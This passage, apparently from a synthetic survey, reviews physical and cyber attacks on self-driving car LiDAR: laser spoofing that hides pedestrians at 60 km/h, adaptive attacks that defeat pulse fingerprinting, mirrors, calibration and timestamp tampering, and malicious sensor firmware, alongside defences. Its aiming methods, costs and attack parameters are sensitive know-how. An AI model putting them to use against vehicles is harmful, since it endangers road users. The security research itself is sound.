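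A detector may still find an object that has lost many of its points, so the team applied the measured removal rates to simulated scans of a vehicle up to 14 m ahead. Compared with the VLP-16, the success of removal fell by 35% on average on the Helios and by 63% on the XT32. The XT32's fingerprint had lowered the success of injection by only 3%. The fingerprint lets about a hundred of the attacker's pulses through, which often creates enough false points for a detector to report a car, but a real car that loses that many points usually has plenty left.

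The choice of training data involved a similar trade-off. Detectors trained on nuScenes scans can recognise a car from ten points. It was hard to make them miss real cars but easy to fool them with false ones. Detectors trained on Waymo's scans or for the Apollo driving system were better at rejecting false cars but worse at detecting real ones under attack.

In a physical test, high-frequency removal hid five real cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 frames over ten seconds. In driving simulations, Apollo controlled a car approaching a sedan at 40 km/h. With the VLP-16, VLP-32c or Helios, the car hit the sedan in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 m away. When the attack began at 10 m, the car hit the sedan in at most one trial in ten, presumably because it had already braked. With the XT32, the car did not hit the sedan at any attack distance.

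### From the roadside at 60 km/h

The sensor stood still in all of these physical tests. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed past work and found no experiment that had attacked a vehicle passing at more than 5 km/h, or from more than 15 m away. They moved the laser to the roadside and aimed it at an approaching car.

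Aiming is difficult because a LiDAR a hundred metres away is a tiny target, and an error of one degree misses it by 1.7 m. Earlier teams had looked for the sensor with an ordinary camera, which worked at 5 m in the new tests but failed at 10 m. However, a LiDAR has to emit infrared light, so it shows up as a bright spot on an infrared camera. With such a camera, the team found three different sensors at least 90% of the time at 20 m, and on the road they tracked the car from 110 m. They also widened the beam to allow for small aiming errors. With a single narrow beam, the share of points removed at 20 to 30 m dropped from 97% to 61%.

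The team also developed an attack on sensors with pulse fingerprinting. Such a sensor appears to accept any pair of pulses whose interval is right to within some tolerance T_α. If the attacker's pulses are a time T_A apart, the chance of a match is, ideally,

P = min(1, T_α / T_A)

so pulses that are close enough together always pass. Firing that fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses. The new version, adaptive high-frequency removal, therefore fires only while the sensor is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide. This requires some synchronisation, but the attacker only has to know roughly which way the sensor is facing, not when it will fire each pulse.

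Indoors, the adaptive attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all the points from another fingerprinting sensor, the Hesai AT128, in an area 20° wide and 16° high. The ordinary version never removed more than about 20%. On the XT32, widening the area to 60° reduced the share of points removed to 38%, because the laser had less time to cool. Outdoors, with the sensor and target both stationary, the attack made Apollo's detector miss a car 12 m away 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The fingerprint that had prevented every simulated collision in the nine-sensor study therefore did not stop an attack designed to defeat it.

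For the driving tests, the team rented a private road. They put the laser and a pedestrian 10 m apart, each 2 m to the side of the lane. A human driver approached with the LiDAR on the car's roof, four times at each speed, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The team attacked the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, with ordinary high-frequency removal, and the AT128 with the adaptive version. They also used a different detector for each sensor.

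Sato and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. These figures can be compared directly if success means that the detector missed the pedestrian. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian, with the attack figures from the runs at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
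|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

Between 20 and 40 m, the Horizon's detector found the pedestrian every time without the laser and almost never with it. The car's speed made little difference. At 20 to 30 m, the attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time at all six speeds. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 m, not counting reaction time, so a vehicle that relied on this detector alone would probably detect the pedestrian too late.

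The AT128 results are weaker than the success rates suggest. Beyond 40 m, the attack hid the pedestrian completely. At 20 to 30 m, it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without the attack, so this figure doesn't show that the laser had any effect. Closer than 10 m, the detector apparently did better under attack than without it.

Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at short range mainly to their receiver. The adaptive attack fires only after the receiver detects the sensor's light, which it sometimes failed to do. These failures could explain a result no better than the no-attack rate, but not the reversal below 10 m. Perhaps the runs differed in some other way, or the team counted the two rates differently.

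The team also injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. They used a synchronised attack on a VLP-32c, an older sensor with predictable timing, and kept the wall at a fixed place on the road. The wall had about 250 points on average at 50 to 60 m and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 m, where it spanned roughly 10°. Injection needs more control over each point than removal does, but it may not have to last for as many frames in a row, because a false wall that appears in only a few may be enough to cause hard braking.

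The last experiments were end-to-end tests on a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its LiDAR was again a VLP-32c, and the software found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped 7 m before an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under high-frequency removal, it drove into the mock car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of an injected wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. The team did not report how many times they repeated either test.

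No single experiment combined high speed, a self-driving vehicle and a newer sensor. The 60 km/h tests had a human driver, and the crash happened at walking pace with a sensor that has neither random timing nor fingerprinting. The road was straight and flat, and the team knew the LiDAR's height beforehand, so they only had to aim left and right. They argue that most fast driving is on such roads. The specially built equipment cost about $2,300. They also used about $11,000 of general laboratory equipment, most of which they say cheaper devices could replace. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own defences.

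### Interference with the electronics

Radio interference can erase points without sending light into the sensor, because the wires and circuit boards inside a LiDAR act as unintended antennas. *PhantomLiDAR* identifies several vulnerable parts. In the receiving circuit, a strong signal can swamp the small electrical pulse that an echo produces. Interference can also disturb the sensors that monitor the LiDAR. In one test, the internal temperature reading of a VLP-16 swung between −200 and 150 °C instead of staying near 40 °C. The LiDAR's fault protection then apparently treated its own points as invalid.

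The researchers distinguished these two effects by slowly turning the signal down. At some frequencies the missing points returned gradually, as they would if the interference were overwhelming a circuit, while at others they returned all at once, which fits a fault warning clearing. Interference with the part that measures rotation had a more lasting effect. The VLP-16's reported speed fell from 600 to 19 rpm, and the sensor shut down until someone restarted it.

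All five LiDARs in the study lost points, but only the VLP-16 and the RoboSense RS-16 lost the entire cloud. With the other three, the attacker had little control over which part disappeared, whereas an attacker using a laser can at least choose the range of directions affected. The attacker could also shut down two of the five sensors, from 30 and 50 cm away.

Weaker interference moves points instead of removing them. It shifted points along their rays by up to about 10 cm, but the attacker could not choose each shift. A small change in frequency turned a wave-like pattern of errors into an apparently random one. When the researchers added random errors of up to 10 cm to KITTI driving scans, five detectors kept at least 92% of their usual average precision, a standard measure of detection quality. Xiang and colleagues' digital attack needed shifts of only about 2 cm on a car to fool a classifier.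 The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that per-point attacks work because the attacker chooses each shift, not because the shifts are large.

Radio signals can also inject points if the attacker shapes them and synchronises them with the sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* reports more than 16,000 false points on a VLP-16, in a ring around the sensor, and the outline of a pedestrian on both the VLP-16 and the RS-16. Injecting points this way requires as much timing information as a laser attack, while removing points requires none. For removal, the attacker still has to know the model of LiDAR and test a similar sensor beforehand to find a frequency that works.

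The main limit is distance. Within 1.5 m of a VLP-16, the equipment could hide a car from any direction. The longest successful attack was from 5.5 m, nearly in line with the sensor and the target. Aim mattered less. From 1 m away, the antenna could point 35° to the side or 40° up or down and still hide the car.

The researchers also tried to hide their own car from a moving vehicle fitted with a VLP-16. They succeeded in 436 of 500 frames while driving close to the vehicle, and in 167 of 200 frames from the roadside as it turned. The vehicle stayed below 10 km/h, and the roadside attack worked within 4 m. They did not test a commercial self-driving car. They suggest three defences, all of which add cost: metal shielding, filters that block signals outside the sensor's normal frequencies, and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires. The sensors in the study had already passed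 standard interference tests.

### Mirrors beside and on the road

A mirror needs neither power nor timing, because it redirects the sensor's own light. Most surfaces scatter a laser pulse, but a mirror sends nearly all of it in one direction:

v_out = v_in − 2(v_in·n)n

Here v_in and v_out are the directions of the light before and after reflection, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. If the reflected light goes up into the sky, no echo returns, and the sensor detects neither the mirror nor anything behind it. If the light hits another object, the echo comes back by way of the mirror. The sensor assumes a straight path and reports a point behind the mirror, at a distance of

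d = (sensor to mirror) + (mirror to object)

If a mirror 10 m from the sensor reflects a wall 5 m from the mirror, the wall appears 15 m away in the direction of the mirror.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects outdoors. They parked a car 4 m from a half-metre-tall traffic cone and stood a 60 by 40 cm mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the scan in both ten-second runs at each of the four mirror angles they tried. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the LiDAR would have detected the board. The test was easy for the attacker, since the car did not move and the mirror covered the whole cone. Hiding a car this way would take a much larger mirror.

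To create a false object, Yahia and colleagues drove at 8 km/h towards a set of square mirrors, each 30 cm wide, starting about 20 m away. Two mirrors produced a small cluster of points, and six produced a dense one about the size and shape of a vehicle. With the mirrors at 30°, the cluster appeared briefly when the car was close, while at 60° it appeared earlier and lasted longer. They also report that such false objects triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware.

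To simulate the attack, the team fitted a formula for how far to the side the false object appears, using the car's distance from the mirror d and the mirror angle θ:

X = c_X·d·tan(2θ) + δ_X

The constants c_X and δ_X come from the measurements. As printed, the formula has no value at 45°, one of the three angles tested, because the tangent of 90° is undefined. The outdoor recordings are therefore better evidence than simulations that rely on the formula.

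The mirrors cost about $60 in total. An attacker can choose the mirrors' size, position and angle, but the false object is always a reflection of something nearby. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting cannot help, because the sensor receives only pulses that it emitted. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal cameras and comparison with other sensors as defences, and acknowledge that both have practical limits.

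A reflecting surface on the road can remove LiDAR points and make a detector report a car that isn't there, without hiding any real object. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack, called Shadow Hack. A flat mirror sheet in the lane erases the points from the road surface under it, leaving a gap that resembles the empty area behind a real car, where the car's body blocks the laser.

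The team traced this weakness to the training data. KITTI's labellers also marked cars that were almost entirely out of view. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contained no points, and about a tenth contained ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to infer a car from the gap alone.

The attacker only needs to choose the lengths of the sheet's near and far edges and the distance between them. Kobayashi and colleagues searched for the shape that produced the most false detections at distances of 7 to 17 m. The smallest of the best shapes was 5 m long and about 1.5 m wide. Mirror sheets removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of the road points on average across five LiDARs. Infrared-absorbing cloth worked well only on the VLP-16.

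In simulation, the gap fooled PointPillars every time between 11 and 21 m, and SECOND-IoU almost every time between 8 and 23 m. Both detectors divide the scene into cells. The gap never fooled PointRCNN, which classifies individual points. The result also depended on the spacing of the laser rays on the road. With a 128-laser sensor, the attack worked at 4 to 12 m and again beyond 21 m, but failed between 14 and 18 m, where the rays were closer together. In physical tests with PointPillars, the success rate was 100% at 10 m and 98% at 15 m.

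All three detectors were trained on KITTI, so the attack may not work on detectors whose training labels leave out cars without points. The simulations also counted any detection with a confidence of at least 0.1, the software's default, which is a low threshold for a braking decision. The team's defence, a check called BBValidator, stopped every attack in their tests and kept detection accuracy high.

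### Recovering a jammed scan

High-frequency removal is easy to recognise because it leaves random points scattered through the affected area. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern in both of their studies of the attack, and the same group later reported detecting it at least 90% of the time at cruising speeds. A vehicle that detects the attack can slow down, but it still has to steer without the missing points, because filters for stray points can only delete the false ones.

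The real echoes still reach the sensor, however. For each measurement, a LiDAR records the full waveform, which is the strength of the incoming light over time. It then picks one peak, usually the strongest, and discards the rest. Under attack, the strongest peak is usually a false pulse, but the waveform often still contains the weaker true echo. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, use the full waveform to rebuild the scan.

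Their method relies on simultaneous firing, which makes the same false pulses appear on every ray measured at that moment. True echoes arrive at different times, because each ray hits something at a different distance. A neural network called PULSAR-Net compares the waveforms and labels each moment as background, a true echo or an attack pulse. If A is the recorded waveform and M is 1 wherever the network finds an attack pulse and 0 elsewhere, the cleaned waveform is

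A_clean = A × (1 − M)

and the sensor software then picks the strongest remaining peak as usual.

The team trained the network entirely on simulated attacks. On simulated test scans with several simultaneous measurements, it restored 83% to 90% of the points to within 0.5 m of their true distance. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms restored at most 45%. With only one measurement at a time, the network restored about 70% of the points, but detectors trained on nuScenes found almost no objects in the restored scans. The remaining errors evidently prevented detection, so a high share of restored points does not by itself ensure that a vehicle can detect objects.

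For a physical test, the team worked with a manufacturer to build a LiDAR that outputs its waveforms and takes 96 measurements at once. They attacked it with high-frequency removal and labelled 3,106 vehicles in 700 frames. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92% of the vehicles the attack had erased in stationary scenes and 73% of those erased while driving at up to 30 km/h.

The method needs access to waveforms, which LiDARs normally discard, and a sensor that takes simultaneous measurements. The network processed about 32 scans a second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. Yoshida and colleagues propose running it only when another program detects an attack. They describe the simulated attack used for training as stronger than any existing one, but its pulses are less frequent than those of the adaptive attack from the roadside study. The physical tests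 used only the ordinary version. They also did not examine how often the reconstruction creates nonexistent objects during driving, which could cause the same unnecessary braking as an injected wall.

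## Tampering with LiDAR calibration, timing and firmware

An attacker can also tamper with the LiDAR itself, or with how the vehicle uses the LiDAR's data. The table lists the main routes, roughly in order of how deep into the vehicle the attacker has to get.

| Route | Access needed | What the attacker can set |
|---|---|---|
| False vehicle motion | Radio signals that mislead satellite navigation | A smooth warp of the whole scan |
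| Film over the sensor | Touching the outside of the vehicle | A change of viewing direction, fixed once the film is on |
| Altered extrinsic calibration | The stored values, or the sensor's mounting | Six numbers for the whole scan |
| Delayed data | The vehicle's internal network | The age of each scan |
| Altered packets or firmware | The data or software of one sensor | A distance and a brightness on each ray |
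| Altered point list | The vehicle's software, after it has calculated the points | All three coordinates of every point |

Only the last route gives the attacker the freedom that a digital per-point attack assumes.

### Six numbers for a whole scan

If an attacker alters the stored extrinsic calibration, every point x in the scan moves by the same rule:

x′ = R·x + t

Here R is the added rotation and t is the added shift. A rotation has three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) and a shift has three components, so the attacker controls six numbers, compared with 3,072 in a per-point attack on 1,024 points. The same rotation and shift apply to everything in the scan, so the attacker cannot move one car without moving the others.

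Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis. For a point 30 m straight ahead, a yaw error of 1° gives

x′ = (30·cos 1°, 30·sin 1°) = (29.995 m, 0.52 m)

With a yaw error of 1°, a point 30 m away shifts 0.52 m sideways and its distance hardly changes, a movement that a false echo cannot produce. The shift grows with range, from 17 cm at 10 m to 1.75 m (about half the width of a lane) at 100 m. A pitch error of 1° moves the same point 0.52 m up or down instead, so a flat road seems to rise or fall ahead of the car. Software that separates the road from obstacles by height might then confuse the two.

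These shifts are far larger than the 2 cm shifts in the digital attack on a car, but they leave the distance between any two points unchanged. The car keeps its shape, so a detector that found it before will probably still find it, but in the wrong place. Miscalibration therefore threatens the localisation of objects more than their detection.

An attacker who could change the sensor's intrinsic calibration could bend the point cloud as well as move it. This calibration includes the angle of each beam, so a 64-beam LiDAR with a vertical and a horizontal correction for each beam would store 128 numbers. Lee and colleagues found small manufacturing errors of this kind in vertical beam angles. But changing the angles would produce the same distortion in every scan, whatever the beams hit.

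Tampering with these values may not require compromising the sensor's main software. Manufacturers use code signing so that a device can check that its software is authentic, but *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* notes that the signature typically doesn't cover calibration tables, and that technicians can often rewrite calibration settings in the field. Someone could also make the stored values wrong without changing them, by pushing the sensor out of position.

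### How much misalignment costs a detector

Misalignment also affects detectors that combine a camera with a LiDAR, because they have to match each part of the image with the right points. In *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on nuScenes driving data by adding random errors to the stored camera positions and comparing several ways of combining the data. The table gives the mean average precision (0 to 100) for the existing method that did best on aligned data and for their own method, which they trained with some misalignment.

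| Largest random error | Best existing method | Trained with misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| 10 cm | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| 1 m | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| 1° | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| 3° | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| 10 cm and 1° together | 54.1 | 56.2 |

An error of up to 1° lowered the existing method's score by less than three points. An attacker would probably do more damage, because the errors were random and an attacker could pick the most harmful direction within the same limit. Kårefjärds and colleagues also disturbed only the cameras, so the LiDAR points, and the boxes based on them, could stay in the right place. If an attacker altered the LiDAR's position relative to the vehicle, the boxes would move with the points.

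The nuScenes score also tolerates small position errors. It averages the results of four tests, which count a detection as correct if its centre lies within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m of the true centre. A car detected 0.52 m to one side of its true position fails only the 0.5 m test.

### Detecting a misaligned sensor

A vehicle can check its calibration while driving by comparing LiDAR and camera data. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) project the LiDAR points onto the camera image and process the two with separate neural networks, trained to produce similar outputs for the same spot when the sensors line up and different ones when they don't. A further network classifies the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated. The check takes 26.5 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, fast enough to run on every scan.

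In 4,541 frames from the KITTI driving data, the method detected 98.0% of rotation errors between 0.5° and 1° and 98.4% of shifts between 4 and 10 cm, without false alarms. It would very likely detect the 1° yaw error in the example above.

A careful attacker can get around it in two ways. The first is to keep the error small. Tahiraj and colleagues trained the networks to accept errors of up to 0.3° and 2 cm as normal, and did not test rotations between 0.1° and 0.5°. A yaw error of 0.3° moves a point by 16 cm at 30 m and by 52 cm at 100 m. The second is to change the stored positions of the camera and the LiDAR together, so that the two sensors would still agree with each other but both would be wrong relative to the vehicle. Lee and colleagues' finding that agreement between sensors does not prove accuracy also applies here.

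### What a certificate against rotation covers

A certificate would avoid the question of how clever the attacker is, because it guarantees a result for every rotation within a range. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, produced the first such certificates for detectors that combine a camera and a LiDAR. They run the detector on many copies of a scene, each with different random noise, and take the median output. They repeat this over a grid of rotation angles. For any angle between the grid points, the median confidence cannot fall below the lowest value, across the grid, of a certain lower percentile q:

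q = Φ( −√( M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p² ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_x and σ_p are the amounts of noise added to the image and the points. M_x and M_p are the largest changes in the image and the point cloud between any angle and the nearest grid angle. A finer grid makes these changes smaller and the guarantee stronger.

In *COMMIT*, however, Huang and colleagues rotate the car ahead by up to 30° in a driving simulator and leave the sensors in place, so the rotation does not represent a sensor error. For rotations of up to 10°, the method could guarantee in 89% of 62 scenes that the CLOCs detector would report the car with at least 80% confidence. For rotations of up to 30°, it could do so in 50%. The method guaranteed that another detector, FocalsConv, would detect the car in every scene, but it could not guarantee in any of them that the reported box would overlap the real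 car by at least half.

Huang and colleagues say that their framework extends to any change that a few parameters can describe, including miscalibration. The amount of computation would be a serious obstacle. Their test varied a single angle, using 600 steps and 1,000 noisy copies per step, so the detector had to run 600,000 times for each scene. Six parameters with only 20 steps each would make 64 million combinations, before adding any noisy copies.

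Rotating the sensor also moves every point in the scan, not just those on one car. At 30 m, a rotation of half a 0.1° step moves a point 2.6 cm. Over 10,000 points, this gives an L2 distance of 2.6 m, about ten times the noise level of 0.25 that Huang and colleagues used. q then falls to almost zero, so the grid would have to be much finer.

None of these three studies shows an attacker causing a miscalibration. Kårefjärds and colleagues and Tahiraj and colleagues change numbers in software to simulate errors from heat, vibration and poor initial calibration. Huang and colleagues simulate a different rotation. The results show how a misaligned sensor would affect certain detectors, but not how easily someone could misalign one on purpose.

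### False motion within a scan

A LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to complete a turn, and the vehicle moves during that time. Software corrects for this by shifting each point according to the vehicle's estimated motion. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on this correction. If the vehicle relies on satellite navigation to estimate its motion, an attacker who sends false navigation signals could make the software apply the wrong correction without touching the LiDAR or its data.

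In tests, small errors in the car's assumed path made detection software miss objects or report them in the wrong place, and the attack transferred to other detectors. Li and colleagues also developed a version in which the false path follows a polynomial, a smooth curve set by a few numbers, so that the motion looks natural. The tests supplied the false path directly rather than by misleading a real car's navigation.

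The geometry limits how much a smooth false path can bend a single object. If the vehicle's assumed velocity is wrong by Δv, a point measured s seconds from the reference moment moves by

δ = Δv·s

If the assumed speed is wrong by 1 m/s, points at the start and end of a rotation shift by 10 cm relative to each other. But the beam sweeps across a car that spans 15° of the rotation in about 4 milliseconds, so the car's two sides shift by only 4 mm. To stretch the car by 10 cm, the assumed speed would have to be wrong by 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. A sudden jump in the assumed position could split the car, but a comparison with the wheel speeds would probably reveal it. Detectors that merge several successive scans may be more vulnerable because the error has longer to build up.

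### Old data with a new timestamp

Delaying a scan does not change any of its points, so checking whether the points look realistic will not detect the attack. The attacker can choose only how old the scan is, and so is limited to scenes the sensor has already recorded.

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe an attack they call DejaVu. They assume that the attacker already has access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through a maintenance port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a component altered before delivery. The attacker could then disrupt the clocks that synchronize the sensors, falsify timestamps, or impersonate a sensor and resend old scans as new.

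On KITTI data, delaying the LiDAR by a single frame, about a tenth of a second, lowered the MVXNet detector's average precision from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera by up to five frames had almost no effect.

Part of the fall for cars may come from the scoring. Kårefjärds and colleagues note that KITTI counts a car as found only if the reported box and the true one overlap by at least 70%, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. For two equal boxes of length L that lie a distance s apart along their length,

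overlap = (L − s) / (L + s)

Overlap-based scoring counts a 4 m car as missed once its detected position is off by 0.71 m. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so a scan delayed by that long shows a parked car ahead 1.4 m too far away. The overlap drops to 48%, and the car is scored as missed even though the detector reported it. An error of 1.4 m could still matter to a braking vehicle, but it is much less dangerous than not detecting the car.

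A second detector, BEVFusion, had its score for cars on nuScenes fall from 88.8 to 30.5 with a delay of one LiDAR frame, but the score stayed at 30.5 with delays of two to five frames. It should have continued to fall, because objects keep moving as the delay grows, and Shahriar and colleagues do not explain why it didn't.

Camera delays do more harm when the task is tracking cars from frame to frame. A three-frame camera delay reduced one tracking program's accuracy by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same amount had little effect, because the two streams still matched.

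In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues tested four other detectors on KITTI recordings by pairing each image with an older scan, or each scan with an older image. They required an overlap of only 50%. The table shows the share of cars that each detector found in city traffic.

| Detector | No delay | LiDAR 0.2 s late | Camera 0.2 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
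| CLOCs | 84% | 20% | 22% |
| EPNet | 89% | 23% | 80% |
| Frustum ConvNet | 67% | 21% | 21% |
| VirConv-L | 83% | 76% | 81% |

A late camera image leaves the LiDAR points in the correct positions, so the drop to about a fifth for CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet in the camera column is probably a real loss of detections, not just an error in position. VirConv-L still found 74% of the cars when the LiDAR data were 1.6 seconds old. Finkenzeller and colleagues credit its design, which combines the raw data early, but MVXNet also combines data early and lost most of its score.

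Longer delays did not always lower the score further. In some scenes it rose again because a second car had moved into the first car's place, and a detector that processes each frame separately cannot tell the two apart.

Finkenzeller and colleagues assume that the vehicle protects its data with authentication codes, which reveal any change to a message. A delayed message passes this check because its contents are unchanged. Deliberate delays are also hard to distinguish from the normal variation in how long messages take to arrive.

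Shahriar and colleagues tested most directly how the attack affects driving decisions. In a simulated district of Tokyo, they fed the self-driving software Autoware old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a car that had already passed, and in a third it lost track of its own position and hit a kerb. They also built a three-computer network that replayed KITTI data at one frame per second, and false timestamps made it pair images with the wrong scans. They did not test a physical vehicle, and they acknowledge that natural variation in network delays could make the attack less precise.

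### Film over the sensor

The least technical form of tampering is to stick something on the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack called "Perspective-Shift", which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker places a particular kind of tape over a LiDAR or a camera. This requires physical contact, but both sensors sit on the outside of the car, where an owner may not look closely at them. Laskov gives no measurements.

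Judging by the name, the tape changes the direction of the sensor's light. In the equation p = o + d·u, the LiDAR would still record the old direction u while its light travelled along a new one. Tape that bent the light by 1° would move a point at 30 m by 0.52 m, as a yaw error of 1° does, but only in the part of the view that it covered. It could therefore distort the scene in ways that a single rotation of the whole cloud cannot. The attacker could not adjust the tape once the car had driven off. As with a mirror, timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting would not help.

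### Malicious software inside the sensor

Malicious software inside the LiDAR gives an attacker much finer control. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* placed dormant malicious code in an Ouster OS1-128, between the part that processes the echoes and the part that sends out the points. A short coded light signal activates the code, which then adds fake points or deletes real ones without further input. Unlike a spoofing laser's pulses, this signal only has to arrive once, and it can reach the sensor by reflecting off a wall or ceiling. The researchers activated the code from about 90 m away, and from the roadside as a car drove past at up to 56 km/h.

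The code could add a walking person to the scan. A detector reported the false person in every frame where the figure was walking in one recording, and in 6,148 of 8,006 frames (77%) in a second, longer one. The detector's average confidence in the false person was 0.35 to 0.37, compared with a median of 0.21 for real people in the same recordings. The false person's point density was within 5% of that of real people, so a filter for unusual density would not have found it.

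The researchers then tested an autonomous vehicle that was already in service and ran its usual driving software. They demonstrated three effects, once each:

- The LiDAR stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- False people appeared in its path, and the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route.
- The points from a traffic barrel disappeared, and the vehicle drove into the barrel.

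The vehicle also had cameras, which were working normally. These tests were end-to-end, and the collision shows more than a detector's score could. But each effect was demonstrated only once, so the tests establish only that the outcomes are possible. The activation method was also imperfect, since sunlight occasionally triggered the code by accident during outdoor driving tests.

The hardest step for a real attacker is getting the code into the sensor, and the study did not attempt it. Ouster's engineers helped modify the firmware in a closed test environment, and the paper states that this does not reveal a weakness in the company's products or supply chain. It argues that the step is feasible because LiDAR parts and software come from many suppliers. A supplier could insert code before the manufacturer signs the finished software, and the signature would still be valid. An attacker could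 also compromise the update system. Either route could reach many vehicles at once, whereas a roadside laser attack affects one at a time.

### The US review of Chinese sensors

Concern about the supply chain has already reached industry and government. *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* (Gil, 2026) relays an August 2026 TechCrunch report that the Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, is examining Chinese-made LiDARs for security flaws. TechCrunch's two unnamed sources said that one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the review. The laboratory told TechCrunch it could not discuss the project.

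The review matters commercially because Chinese manufacturers have helped cut the price of a sensor from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred. Members of Congress have proposed at least two bills to ban Chinese LiDARs. Lawmakers and security officials worry that the sensors could send sensitive information to China, or that someone could disable vehicles by switching the sensors off remotely.

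*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* showed that malicious firmware can stop a vehicle by shutting down its LiDAR. The test used an American company's sensor with the maker's cooperation, so it shows what such firmware could do but not who has installed any. The Idaho review has no published findings, and according to Gil, TechCrunch described the widespread disabling of Chinese LiDARs as only a concern.

### Whether write access makes per-point attacks realistic

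The main objection to digital attacks on point clouds is that they assume write access. Compromised firmware seems to remove this objection, because malicious code inside a sensor has that access. Such code could also set a distance after the sensor's noise had entered the measurement, avoiding the 10 cm error that Sato and colleagues found in the false points they created with a laser.

How freely an attacker can alter the data depends on its form. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, consider an attacker who can change the data packets of a single sensor. A packet stores distances and brightness values for a fixed set of beam angles, not x, y and z coordinates. The attacker, like one using a laser, can therefore set only one distance per ray and cannot move a point 2 cm sideways. To set all three coordinates, the attacker has to reach beyond the sensor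 to the software that turns packets into points or the memory where it keeps them.

Computing the perturbation is also difficult. Xiang and colleagues optimised theirs for each object, with full knowledge of the network. Hallyburton and colleagues assume that code in a sensor must process each scan in real time, without access to the detector. The code may also lack information about where the sensor is mounted on the vehicle. An attacker could prepare a perturbation using another network, but Xiang and colleagues' shifted points rarely fooled networks they were not optimised for.

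Even an attacker who overcame these problems would have little reason to keep the changes small. Someone who can set any ray to any distance can delete a barrel or add a person without knowledge of the neural network. The malicious firmware in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* did this. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection about the altered stop sign.

A possible reply is that small changes are better at evading integrity checks. Whether they are depends on what the checks measure. Hallyburton and colleagues describe four basic ones that a vehicle could run on a LiDAR's packets:

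- The scan has no more than one point per ray, or two if the sensor records two echoes.
- The scan has at least a certain number of points, since most rays normally produce an echo.
- The packets arrive at regular intervals.
- If the sensor records two echoes, the second is farther away than the first.

None of these checks measures how far a point has moved. An attacker can replace the distances on a few hundred rays with those of a fake person without changing the number, order or timing of the points. Per-point attacks that add points may do worse against these checks, because each new point needs a ray that had no echo.

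The size of a change also doesn't affect whether authentication codes detect it. They detect any change made after the sensor has protected the message, even one of a millimetre, but not changes made earlier by the sensor's own firmware, whether the attacker has moved one point or added a fake crowd.

Attackers have more reason to keep their changes small when a system checks the LiDAR against something else, such as a camera, a map or the previous scan. A camera image can reveal that a barrel is missing from the LiDAR data, but not that all of a car's points have moved by a centimetre. Hallyburton and colleagues report that monitoring for disagreement between sensors cut the success rate of attacks that add false objects to under 20%, so large changes carry some risk of discovery.

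Still, a small perturbation works only if it makes the detector miss or mislabel the car. If the vehicle compares each sensor's detected objects, the camera will report a car and the LiDAR will not, just as if the attacker had deleted all the car's points. The small change has an advantage over deletion only if the vehicle compares the raw measurements or investigators later examine a recording. The investigators would find an intact car in the points and might blame the neural network.

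A per-point attack on a working vehicle therefore seems to need an attacker who can alter the calculated points, knows the detector, can compute the changes within a tenth of a second and has to get past a check of the raw data. The firmware study did not measure how well such checks detect its large changes, so it is unclear how often an attacker would need small ones.

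## Depth cameras and false distance

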